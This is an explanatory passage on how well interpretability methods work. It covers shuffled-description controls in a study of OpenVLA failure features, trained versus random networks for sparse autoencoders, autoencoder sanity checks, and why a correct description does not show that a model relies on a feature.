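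A description can score well without being specific to its feature. If many features respond to a robot carrying something, "the arm carries an object" will predict all of them fairly well. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, controlled for this by also testing how well another feature's description predicted each feature. They studied OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions, in 500 simulated attempts at household tasks. They tested descriptions for 12 feature-task pairs on 261 held-out video clips.

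The mean AUC was 0.76 with the real descriptions and 0.58 with the shuffled ones, and the real description did better in 11 of the 12 cases. The table shows five of them.

| Description | Real description | Another feature's description |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying a can to the basket and placing it inside | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Placing a book in the caddy and releasing it | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Moving towards a coffee pot without holding it | 0.72 | 0.46 |
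| Empty arm swinging into the workspace | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Open gripper approaching a coffee pot | 0.42 | 0.95 |

The 11 successes include the empty arm, whose description predicted the feature barely better than chance. In four of the others, the real description's advantage was 0.06 or less. The average advantage was 0.17, but the 95% interval accounting for the choice of features and tasks was −0.01 to 0.35. Rogers and colleagues reasonably treat individual descriptions as hypotheses.

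### Good descriptions of untrained networks

Shuffling descriptions doesn't show whether a feature reflects anything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted sparse autoencoders to trained language models and to copies with random weights. In many settings, especially with larger models, descriptions of features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. Comparing trained and random networks in this way is similar to the randomisation tests for attribution maps.

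The descriptions of features in random networks may be correct. A random network still responds differently to different words, so one of its features might activate only on "Tuesday", and a description that mentions Tuesday would predict its activations perfectly. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks tended to respond to only one or a few words, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. The description scores did not capture this difference.

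The autoencoder can also be a source of error. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used activations from a trained language model but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, or kept them close to their random starting values. Descriptions of the features in these restricted versions scored up to 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. They also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four types of autoencoder found only 7% to 9% of those features, although they accounted for 71% of the variance in the activations.

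Better measures may help. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tests scores that compare features with labelled concepts in photographs, and some of these scores clearly separate trained autoencoders from untrained ones. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tests whether features that seem to represent reasoning are described correctly. It inserts three of each feature's most strongly activating words or phrases into text that contains no reasoning. If the feature then becomes much more active, it probably responds to those words rather than to reasoning.

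A description that is wrong, or that fits many features, is a poor explanation of a feature. But even a correct description only shows when the feature is active, not whether the model relies on it. In the robot study, 29 of the 30 attempts that most strongly activated one feature ended in failure. The feature often became active as the arm stalled near an object, so it may only have reflected that the attempt was going wrong. To find out whether the robot's movements depended on the feature, researchers would have to change its activation during an attempt and see whether the arm behaved differently.
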